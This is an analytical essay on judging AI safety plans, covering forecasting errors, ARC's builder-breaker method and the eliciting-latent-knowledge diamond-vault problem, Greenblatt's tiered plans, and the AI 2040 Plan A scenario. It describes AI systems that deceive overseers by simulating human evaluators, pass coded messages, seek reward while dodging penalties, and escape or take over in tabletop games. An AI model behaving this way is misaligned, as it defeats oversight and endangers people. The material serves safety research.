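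Dickens calls a plan depth-first if it is a single chain of steps, and breadth-first if it includes actions that still work when the conditions for the others fail. He wants AI companies to publish breadth-first plans, and thinks alternatives matter most at the top level, in the choice between whole strategies. The arithmetic mostly supports him. For the plan with a 0.43 chance of success, making one of its eight conditions certain raises that chance to 0.48, whereas adding a separate strategy with only a 0.3 chance raises it to 0.60.

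That calculation assumes that neither strategy harms the other, which is often false. For example, a worldwide halt to AI development would hinder a plan that needs increasingly capable AI researchers. A commenter under Dickens's post suggested writing stories about well-behaved AI systems and including them in training data. The commenter expected only a small benefit, but the work would be cheap and wouldn't interfere with other strategies.

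The broadest plan Dickens had found was a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which describes four possible futures and what would have to go right in each. Barnett and Scher favour building the means to shut down dangerous AI development and then halting it. As Dickens reads the report, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions. He adds in a note that the number of conditions is only a rough guide, because their joint probability is what matters. A plan with one condition that has a 0.1 probability of being met is worse than a plan with eight conditions that each have a 0.9 probability.

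### The multiple-stage fallacy

People tend to overrate detailed stories, as the forecasters in Istanbul did. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a natural correction, but it can overcorrect. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting a claim into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and concluding from the tiny product that the claim is almost certainly false. With enough stages, this makes nearly anything look improbable.

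His main example was Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, and a 50% chance at each gave about 2% overall. Trump won, which alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the estimate set the odds for the later stages too low. A candidate who had survived five stages would be far stronger than Trump looked in August 2015, and would have a much better than even chance at the sixth.

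Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use the method more carefully in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, giving each stage a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

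| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
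| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. The ten would need a geometric mean of about 79% for their product to reach even 10%, and theirs is about 58%. They say the method could mislead by leaving out parallel routes or by using probabilities that ignore the earlier stages, and they think they avoided both errors. They have a fair case that they avoided the second. They rated growth in chip production more likely than they otherwise would have, because cheap and capable AI would attract investment. For similar reasons, they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation.

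When the authors posted the estimate on a forum, one critic replied that it was unclear what the first probability, 60%, covered, and suspected them of counting the same difficulties again in later stages. The authors answered that 60% was the chance of having algorithms by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. They said the second stage was separate because algorithms invented in 2038 would leave only a few years for training.

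The critic also thought the authors had overlooked a possibility. AI could automate research first and then develop better training methods and better robots, so an early weakness at physical work need not delay everything. The authors accepted that this could happen, but thought learning from the real world would remain slow, as it had been for self-driving cars.

The critic's best argument was an analogy to adding up five independent, bell-shaped quantities. The chance that the sum is above its average is 1 in 2, but someone who requires each quantity to be above its own average will calculate 1 in 32. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which doesn't answer the objection. One in 32 is the correct chance that all five are above average, but they don't all need to be, because a large surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in another. Allyn-Feuer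 and Sanders did allow for this within their third stage, where very efficient software can compensate for expensive hardware. The critic conceded part of this point but still thought they had greatly underrated how efficient software could become.

The dispute is hard to settle by arguing over one stage at a time. Raising the third stage from 16% to 80% brings the total only to 2%, and raising the second to 80% as well brings it to 4%. Somebody who thinks the total should be 20% has to reject most of the table or find routes that it leaves out. Recent progress doesn't settle the dispute either. 凤凰网科技 reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, still gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, but that is easier to reach because it requires neither cheap robots nor large-scale use.

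Anyone splitting up a plan can guard against these errors by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If Dickens's first condition has a 0.8 chance, and each of the seven later ones has a 0.93 chance once those before it are true, the total is 0.48, compared with 0.17 if all eight are given 0.8 and treated as independent. Where several routes lead to the same result, their combined chance should go into the product as one number. It also helps to write down a direct estimate of the plan's overall chance before multiplying. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that their result was much lower than their intuition, but they trusted the result. With a gap that large, they could reasonably have trusted neither figure until they found which assumption caused most of the difference.

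### What makes a plan feasible

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has published two checklists for plans. Under the essential SAFE criteria, a plan should be sufficient, action-orientated, feasible, and encompassing, so that it covers every country and period it needs to. Under the additional CRISP criteria, a good plan is also clear, robust when parts of it break, informed by evidence, specific, and positive about the future. BlueDot suggests that a plan is probably not specific enough if everyone now working in AI safety could claim to be contributing to it.

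BlueDot's feasibility test generally excludes plans that require people or organisations to act strongly against their own interests. That is a sensible first filter, but interests change, as the Soviet Union's did after Reagan's missile proposal. A better plan includes an explanation of what will change the incentives of anyone who would otherwise refuse.

Google DeepMind's framework has a problem of this kind. When the company decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether rivals have released similarly capable models with few protections, since its own release would then add little danger. Although this is reasonable for a single release, if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. The company says that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations match them, but the framework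 gives its rivals no new reason to do so.

A plan is also more credible if its authors have decided what would make them stop, and if they can undo a step that goes wrong. A proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has both features. Researchers audit a model several times during training, using a variety of methods. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind training as far as necessary, and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as best they can why the problem seems intractable.

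The rule about repeated failure matters because a company that retrains until a model passes will eventually get one that passes, much as Schneier's client eventually got a cipher that his reviewers couldn't break. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model but miss 20% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 17% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in ten does, the figure is 64%. A long run of failed audits is therefore evidence against the model that finally passes. Rewinding can undo training, but it can't recover a stolen model or reverse what a model did while in use.

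The tools a plan needs should either exist already or come with an estimated cost and completion date. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of theirs don't exist. They write that research into the inner workings of models is not yet good enough to check for hidden misalignment, and that nobody has found a reliable way to remove a dangerous capability completely. They describe their approach as a research agenda and give no dates for solving these problems. Monitoring and access controls are much further along, so the second line of defence is currently more credible than the first, although only the first would support AI systems that align their successors.

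A checklist can show that a plan includes a fallback, as Google DeepMind's does, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the fallback stops working just when AI takes over alignment research. To find that out, a reader has to follow the argument and ask what each part is for.

Checklists also tend to assess features separately. A proposed treaty might be sufficient if it banned all large training runs, and feasible if it only required companies to report them. An author who doesn't specify which version is meant can get credit for both. BlueDot supplies a prompt for having an AI model quickly assess a plan against its lists. But neither a person nor an AI can use the lists to establish that a plan's claims are true, and the first item, sufficiency, is one of the hardest questions about any plan.

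### Plans for different amounts of political will

Many of these conditions depend on how much governments and companies are willing to give up for safety. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made that willingness the basis for a whole set of plans. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, each with its own strategy. (His Plan A came out nine months before *AI 2040: Plan A*.)

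| Plan | Who is willing to act | What this provides for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled increase in AI capabilities |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to build political will |

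Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75% risk under Plan E. These are his own judgements, and each assumes the level of political will specified for that plan. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort, yet his estimate still leaves a 25% chance of avoiding takeover. This is compatible with the view in Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023) that failure is not almost certain by default.

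Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, although the gap between the two figures might suggest that everyone should work towards Plan A. The total risk of takeover is the sum, over all five situations, of each situation's probability times the risk in it. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total by 0.68 points. Suppose, for illustration, that the situation in Plan D has a 40% chance of arising, and that better preparation by the small team would cut the risk there by five points. This would lower the total by two points, about as much as shifting three points of probability from E to A. A campaigner for an international agreement could argue that campaigning would shift more than three points, or that a small team with little computing power could not cut the risk by anything like five points.

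## Builder and breaker: testing a proposal by counterexample

A list of conditions shows critics where to attack a plan, but not when an objection is strong enough to reject it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment, decides this with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method, and the breaker describes a plausible situation in which it would fail. Unless the builder can show that the situation couldn't arise, the builder must abandon the method and propose another, however unlikely the situation is.

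Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the game in *Eliciting latent knowledge* while working on how to train an AI model to report what it knows when people can't check its answers.

### The diamond in the vault

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many defences. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions that lead to videos people like.

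Some of those actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The people therefore want to add a second component, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

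The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault. People can see everything that happens, including clumsy tampering, and they reward the reporter for correct answers. The builder hopes that the reporter will keep answering correctly in harder cases.

The breaker replies by describing a world in which to test this. Both the predictor and the people in it reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the people's net has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

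The builder now has to say what a good reporter would do in this world. It would find the diamond among the predictor's points in space and translate the diamond's position into the people's terms. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. It takes the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator.

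| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A robber takes it in full view | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A robber takes it and fakes the video | No | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they get the same score and training does not favor the honest one. If the people labeling the cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

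The builder's last option is to argue that the breaker's world is implausible, for instance because no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues answer that real networks probably do some reasoning of this kind, among much else, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy networks but fail on a simple one. The breaker's counterexample counts only if it is clear that the model understands the question, gives a wrong answer, and has the information to tell that the answer is wrong.

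After losing this round, the builder revises the proposal so that a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the cases truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would now get some answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a human could think of. This reporter passes the training but still misses tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

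Next, the builder suggests using AI assistants to teach people that physics. The breaker points out that this might take far more computing power than training the predictor. This defeats the proposal because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more resources than the unsafe alternative, so that developers have little reason to choose the unsafe one.

### The search behind the game

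The builder is trying to establish that there is a proposal that works in all plausible worlds. In logical notation:

∃p ∀w: p works in w

Here p stands for a proposal and w for a plausible world. Checking every proposal against every world is hopeless, but the game breaks the search into smaller ones:

1. Choose a proposal, and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a plausible world in which the proposal fails. If there is none, stop.
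3. Add that world to the list.
4. Find a proposal that works in every world on the list, and go back to step 2.

Computer scientists use the same loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to generate programs automatically. Their software can often prove at step 2 that no failing case exists, whereas in ARC's version people look for a failing case by thinking and stop when they run out of ideas.

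A proposal that survives has therefore withstood only the objections that these people could find with the effort they spent. Paul Christiano, who described an earlier form of the method in *My research methodology* (2021), did not expect it to yield a proof of safety. At best he hoped for convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful searching for a plausible failure. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of getting that far, and thought that experiments might still reveal failures nobody had anticipated. A researcher who plays both builder and breaker may also miss flaws that others would find, a problem Schneier noticed in people who test their own ciphers.

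Losing a round shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not how often it would fail. The result also depends on what the players accept as plausible. Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he knew when a failure story was good enough to make him abandon an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, which he called a low bar.

A breaker's story sometimes turns out to be implausible. Christiano once imagined a model that predicted events by simulating the world's atoms, then realised that no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He had to give the model a coarser picture of the world, but the revised story caused the same trouble for the method he was testing.

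### A contest for builders

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to act as builders. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"), an entry had to handle every counterexample on a published list, so that ARC would need a new one to break it. This is step 4 of the loop. An entry that did this would earn at least $5,000, even if it didn't solve the whole problem, and an especially promising new idea could earn $50,000.

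ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the entries into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. These are some of the families:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the video |
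| Reward answers that are useful to a second AI | The reporter passes information in code, through its answers to questions people can't check |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | The state may resemble sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Compress the predictor's state until it no longer reveals what a person would believe | The most efficient compression may itself involve simulating a person |
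| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may adopt a new way of modelling the world, and simulating people may be the easiest way to cover it |

Entries of the first kind earned honourable mentions, while the other four families won prizes. ARC could still reply to prize-winning proposals, but some of its replies were weaker than others. To counter the more careful versions of the second proposal, ARC had to make what it considered a substantial extra assumption about how unfavourable the world is. It was also unsure whether any real system could carry out the compression in the fourth counterexample. A proposal that forces the breaker to rely on such assumptions has made some progress, which a record of only wins and losses would not show.

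Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered, which was more overlap than ARC had expected. ARC may have already found most of the promising approaches, or people who had read the same report may have had similar ideas, and we can't tell which from the contest. If the second explanation is right, the 197 entries amount to far fewer than 197 independent searches.

The contest was also a much better test of outside builders than of outside breakers. Entrants could win a prize for a new counterexample, but ARC judged the proposals and supplied most of the objections. It also admitted that its standards had shifted between the two halves of the contest. Contests that pay people to criticise a published plan use outsiders as breakers instead.

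### Where the problem stands in 2026

Nobody has found a method that survives the game. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) provided some of that understanding by formalizing the human simulator counterexample as a theorem.

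Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator who rewards an AI system for answers the evaluator believes to be true. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training process does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training. They prove that this process may then produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest system. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will simulate the evaluator.

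The first result is only about what may happen, and it wouldn't apply to a training process that favoured honest systems over equally successful dishonest ones. Many of the contest entries tried to build in such a preference. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so their results don't cover the mismatch between the two Bayes nets. The theorem therefore shows that rewarding behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, but it leaves open methods that look inside the model. ARC had already told entrants in 2022 that better training data probably wouldn't be enough.

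The old counterexamples are still useful against new methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. Several contest entrants had earlier suggested extrapolating to better evaluators, and ARC replied that if each training example carries a label for the quality of its evaluator, the model may learn what the labelling process produces at each level. It could then behave badly when given a label that the process could never have produced, such as "ideal". This counterexample suggests leaving the best evaluators out of training and testing whether the model's answers match theirs, though it doesn't show that the new method fails in practice.

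Another response is to try to do without a full solution. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) offers safety guarantees for an AI predictor that are meant to hold even though the problem is not fully resolved.

ARC now works mainly on mechanistic explanations, accounts of how a network's calculations produce its behaviour. It wants these to be good enough to predict what a model would do in situations nobody has tested. The part of this work closest to the vault problem is a way of detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. ARC researcher Mike Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that this part has mostly been set aside for now and that nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

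Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He told a commenter that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

### Better counterexamples

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), the alignment researcher Abram Demski suggested several improvements to the game. He prefers to treat it as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, and they divide the labour, with the builder trying not to overlook a good plan and the breaker trying not to accept a bad one.

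A helpful breaker therefore looks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. For example, the human simulator is a counterexample to any proposal that relies on feedback alone, because any feedback that fits what the trainers want to teach also fits an accurate model of how they give feedback. A small technical objection, by contrast, is encouraging for the builder, because it suggests that the breaker found the informal plan plausible and needs more detail to judge it.

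Demski therefore expects the game to have an early phase, in which plans and objections are both informal, and a late phase, in which both are precise. The human simulator counterexample has gone through both phases, beginning in December 2021 as a story about a diamond and becoming a theorem with stated assumptions four and a half years later.

Demski also warns against reading the breaker's objections as predictions. Alignment researchers often point out that an AI system trained by reward might seize control of the reward signal, and readers conclude that the researchers expect this to happen. But the breaker would also object to a plan that relied on the system seizing the signal, which would be about as bad as a plan that relied on it not doing so.

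The game can also use probabilities instead of worst cases. The builder states an assumption and its probability, and the breaker asks whether that probability is high enough. Suppose the builder's argument requires at least one of ten coins to land heads. The breaker points out that all ten might land tails, and the 1 in 1,024 chance of this may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the chance would be negligible. The breaker can also argue that one unlikely counterexample stands for many others, which together are too likely to ignore.

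Demski proposes measuring a plan's safety margin by how many of its assumptions could fail without ruining the case for it. Suppose a plan has three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true. If the only argument for the plan needs two of them, that argument holds with probability 0.81. If there are three arguments, each needing a different pair, one argument still holds if any single assumption fails, and the probability that at least one holds is about 0.97.

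### Is the worst case the right standard?

ARC chose the worst case because it feared a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. Christiano and colleagues also thought simple, extreme cases might be easier to reason about than what real networks do.

Alex Turner objected in the comments under Demski's post that the game led researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they were exploring a tiny and contorted part of the possible solutions.

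Turner's example also involves a diamond. Trainers take a network that has learned by imitating people and reward it for approaching diamonds. The breaker says that the network might come to care about the reward process instead. Players then tend to conclude that simple reward training won't work, and move on to complicated schemes. Turner would rather ask what conditions would lead the network to care about diamonds or about the reward process. Researchers could locate the concepts that guide the network's decisions and watch how reward training builds on them. If experiments could remove much of the uncertainty, it is premature to discard the method before running them.

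Demski answered that the game already allows this, because the builder can dispute a counterexample, including by running an experiment. Turner largely agreed, and said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it. Their real disagreement was about how much experiments can show, which the rules of the game don't settle. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because he didn't see how to generalise with confidence from today's systems to much more capable ones. Turner thought experiments could narrow the uncertainty substantially.

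Later evidence partly supports both sides. According to Christiano, the last few years have made it look more likely that models penalised for bad behaviour will keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. The breaker's worry was therefore worth taking seriously. But the evidence came from real models, which is the kind of evidence Turner was asking for.

Christiano also estimates only a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI. A strict worst-case rule would reject all of those methods, even though by his estimate they could probably work until then. He adds that developers may still apply them badly. He now thinks most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods, and he presents ARC's work as a backup.

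The worst-case standard seems better suited to designing a backup than to judging everything, because a backup has to work in the situations where the main methods fail. A backup is needed, since Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes for models that cheat. But a company choosing which precautions to take next month would be making a mistake if it rejected every one that has a counterexample.

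### Plans that depend on governments

The game is harder to apply to a treaty than to a training method. Christiano compares his failure stories to the hard cases that computer scientists use to test algorithms. But a story about the world can't be specified completely, as a difficult network of points and links can. He thinks this usually matters little for AI training, because the players can make the important details precise when needed. For a treaty, the important details include who wins the next election and what each government believes about the other. Adding such details may make a failure story more convincing, as it did for the forecasters in Istanbul, without making it easier to check.

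Every treaty, good or bad, also fails under a worst-case rule, because the breaker can always say that a major government refuses to sign. No treaty text can guarantee that governments will accept it, whereas a training method might in principle work whatever the network turns out to be like.

The builder can get around this by stating an assumption, as Christiano sometimes does when he can't find a method that works without one. Greenblatt's Plan A, for example, assumes that many governments are willing to cooperate. The players can then argue about whether the governments could carry out the plan and whether the outcome would be good, but somebody still has to estimate how likely adoption is.

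Governments also react to the argument, whereas a network in a test case stays as the breaker described it. Officials can read an objection and change their offer, and new leaders can reverse a refusal, as the Soviet Union's new leaders did over its missiles.

The game works better on the parts of a treaty that deal with cheating. Suppose a treaty bans very large training runs and inspectors count the chips in registered data centres. The breaker describes a government that moves some older chips to a secret site. The builder adds a search for unexplained electricity use, and the breaker splits the training run among many small sites. It is sensible to judge these inspections by the worst case, because a government that meant to cheat would look for their weakest point. Engineers can also check much of the dispute, for instance by measuring how much training slows when the chips are far apart.

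## Writing the plan out as a scenario and attacking it

In scenario scrutiny, the author of a plan tests it by writing a scenario, with dates, in which someone tries the plan, and working out at each step what governments, companies and other important actors would do next. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed this test for AI policy in 2025. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) ends in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently.

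### What writing it out can expose

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) tells planners to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a government in the scenario ignores an obvious advantage, the planner has to explain why or rewrite the step.

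Writing the scenario shows that some proposals have little content. A person who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may try to write it and find that their only idea was that democracy is good. Other proposals stop too early. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the writer Gwern asked what the United States would then do with its year or so of supremacy. It could sabotage China's AI projects, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth, but a strategy that ends with winning doesn't specify which.

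Analogies tend to fail at a particular step, and writing out a scenario helps find it. For example, a planner might propose retraining workers displaced by AGI because retraining has been a normal response to automation. To write the scenario, the planner has to name the jobs that displaced office workers would move into, and ask how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do those jobs too.

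A policy can also miss the main problem. Suppose a company's research is going 50 times faster because of an AI it can't trust, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company risks losing control of the AI if it continues and losing its lead if it stops. A law making the company liable for damage would hardly affect that choice. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability might help against other dangers, such as criminal misuse. It suggests that supporters of a modest policy like this should describe a future in which the policy matters, then ask how likely that future is and how much they had to twist the story to make the policy matter.

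The question about equilibrium is most useful for treaties. Countries that were racing before they signed a treaty will probably look for ways to break out of it afterwards, and a hopeful author can easily forget this. One commenter objected that leaders often act on ego or whim, and that a public insult from Xi Jinping could shift American policy more than any change in the national interest. The group lets actors behave irrationally as long as the author gives the reason, though an author can also use whims to rescue a weak plot.

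The group's best example comes from its own drafting. The group wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So earlier in the story they added a crash programme to develop it, and they changed which policies they wanted governments to pursue now. A list of conditions might well have included "each side can check the other", but putting dates on the steps showed when work on it would have to start.

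The AI Futures Project treats a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement for a plan, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. If nobody can write such a scenario, that is strong evidence against the plan, but having one is not enough to justify adopting the plan.

### Letting other people play the governments

An author who controls every character may unknowingly let the opponents cooperate. In a tabletop exercise, other people make the characters' decisions. Each plays an actor, such as a government, a company or the AI systems, and tries to do what that actor realistically would. Kokotajlo described his group's games in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. The group has run about 100, and a typical game has six or seven turns covering about a year.

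Most games start a few months before AI can do AI research by itself. They usually end with AI systems that could easily take over if they were misaligned, because the players, trying to beat one another, keep giving the AIs more responsibility. In about four games, the players arrived at the same odd situation unscripted. An AI had escaped, and governments had responded by shutting down most of the world's data centres and agreeing to rebuild slowly. Meanwhile, the United States, China or both ran a small secret project on smuggled chips, and the escaped AI hid on scattered laptops. The players ran out of time before finding out who would win.

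Only about ten games have started from the group's own plan, with the organisers telling players that the United States and China have informally agreed to try something like it. These games went better on average, but some still went badly. In about two of them, governments cut the computing power available for AI development without finding out what companies were doing with the rest. Safety research made little progress, a new administration dropped the limits after a few years, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, the AI systems were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

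Since the organisers assume the initial agreement, these games are no evidence about adoption. They are only weak evidence about alignment, because the person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned. They are more informative about how a deal might fail once it has begun, but ten games are too few to give a useful failure rate. If three of ten ended badly and the games were a fair sample of possible futures, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

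### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario with six authors, on 9 July 2026, along with more than a dozen supplements. *AI 2040* presents the adoption of its policies as a recommendation and what happens afterwards as a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
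| 2028 | AI is the main issue in the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, and AI development stops for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Companies in several countries develop more capable AI at a limited pace, in data centres that other countries can inspect |
| Mid-2030s | Governments pause at AI that matches top human experts, and soon only 8% of Americans have paid jobs |
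| Late 2030s | Vast numbers of these AI systems work on alignment |
| 2040 | Governments hand final control of some matters to AI they are confident is aligned, and superintelligence follows |

Kokotajlo reduces the deal to four principles. Governments gain time by banning an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that could follow once AI does AI research. Companies publish their research, including how they train their models and what values they try to give them. Many companies in many countries reach a similar level, so nobody has a monopoly. The countries must be able to undo the growth in computing power if the deal collapses.

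Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can order them to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries then move the chips to licensed sites where each can monitor the other.

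The missing 1.5% of chips partly determines how long the slowdown can last. The authors assume that the other side has hidden these chips and is using them to build the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that this would take more than a decade. They also expect the deal to weaken over time. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI easier to build in secret. The authors chose a slowdown of about ten years as a compromise between these risks and the need for time to work on alignment.

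To make the growth in computing power reversible, each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres. Each might have a remote switch for the other's data centres, or the data centres might be located where the other country could easily seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This is called mutually assured compute destruction ("compute" means computing power).

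The plan does not require the expert-level AI of the 2030s to be fully aligned. The AI stays in secure data centres with too little bandwidth to copy itself out, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor it. Researchers first use it to develop AI they can trust more, and then have that AI work on aligning superintelligence.

### What the authors' odds mean

According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo alone gave a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. In 2025, one of his co-authors, Ryan Greenblatt, had given a 7% risk of AI takeover for the Plan A in his own set of five plans. The 15% and 7% figures aren't directly comparable, because the two plans differ and a total catastrophe may not involve an AI takeover, but they are a reason not to treat 15% as the group's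 agreed estimate.

Multiplying the 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens by the 85% chance that it then avoids total catastrophe gives about a 4–17% chance of both. This result combines the chances of adoption, execution and sufficiency, but the two published figures don't separate all three. If "happening" means that governments adopt the deal, the 15% chance of failure covers both a later collapse of the deal and a failure of alignment. If it means that the deal lasts until 2040, the 5–20% already includes the risk of collapse. The first reading seems more likely, since Kokotajlo counts the deal breaking down among the ways Plan A could fail after governments implement it. On that reading, adoption is by far the largest source of doubt.

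The plan can be worth campaigning for even if it is unlikely to be adopted. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. If Plan A would cut the risk of catastrophe from at least 50% to 15%, each percentage point that campaigning added to its chance of adoption would lower the total risk by at least 0.35 percentage points.

### Would governments adopt it?

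Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thought the explanation for why China would agree amounted to saying that China would like the plan because it fixes everything.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that China is behind and will realise, as AI becomes more capable, how badly the present race is going for it. This is a good reason for China to want some deal, but it may not want this one. Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout. Another critic, Yishan, expected China to accept equality but reject any agreement that made American superiority permanent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thought that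 if Yishan is right, there are probably no terms both countries would accept. He added that peace agreements have often looked impossible until they were signed. Adding detail to the story can't settle this, because the answer depends on what Chinese leaders would accept several years from now.

The scenario tests American adoption even less. Alexander acknowledges that the authors assumed a wise and farsighted United States, while requiring its rivals to behave believably. Anyone advising the American government has to imagine it taking the advice, but this means the authors didn't apply their own question about incentives to the country that has to move first.

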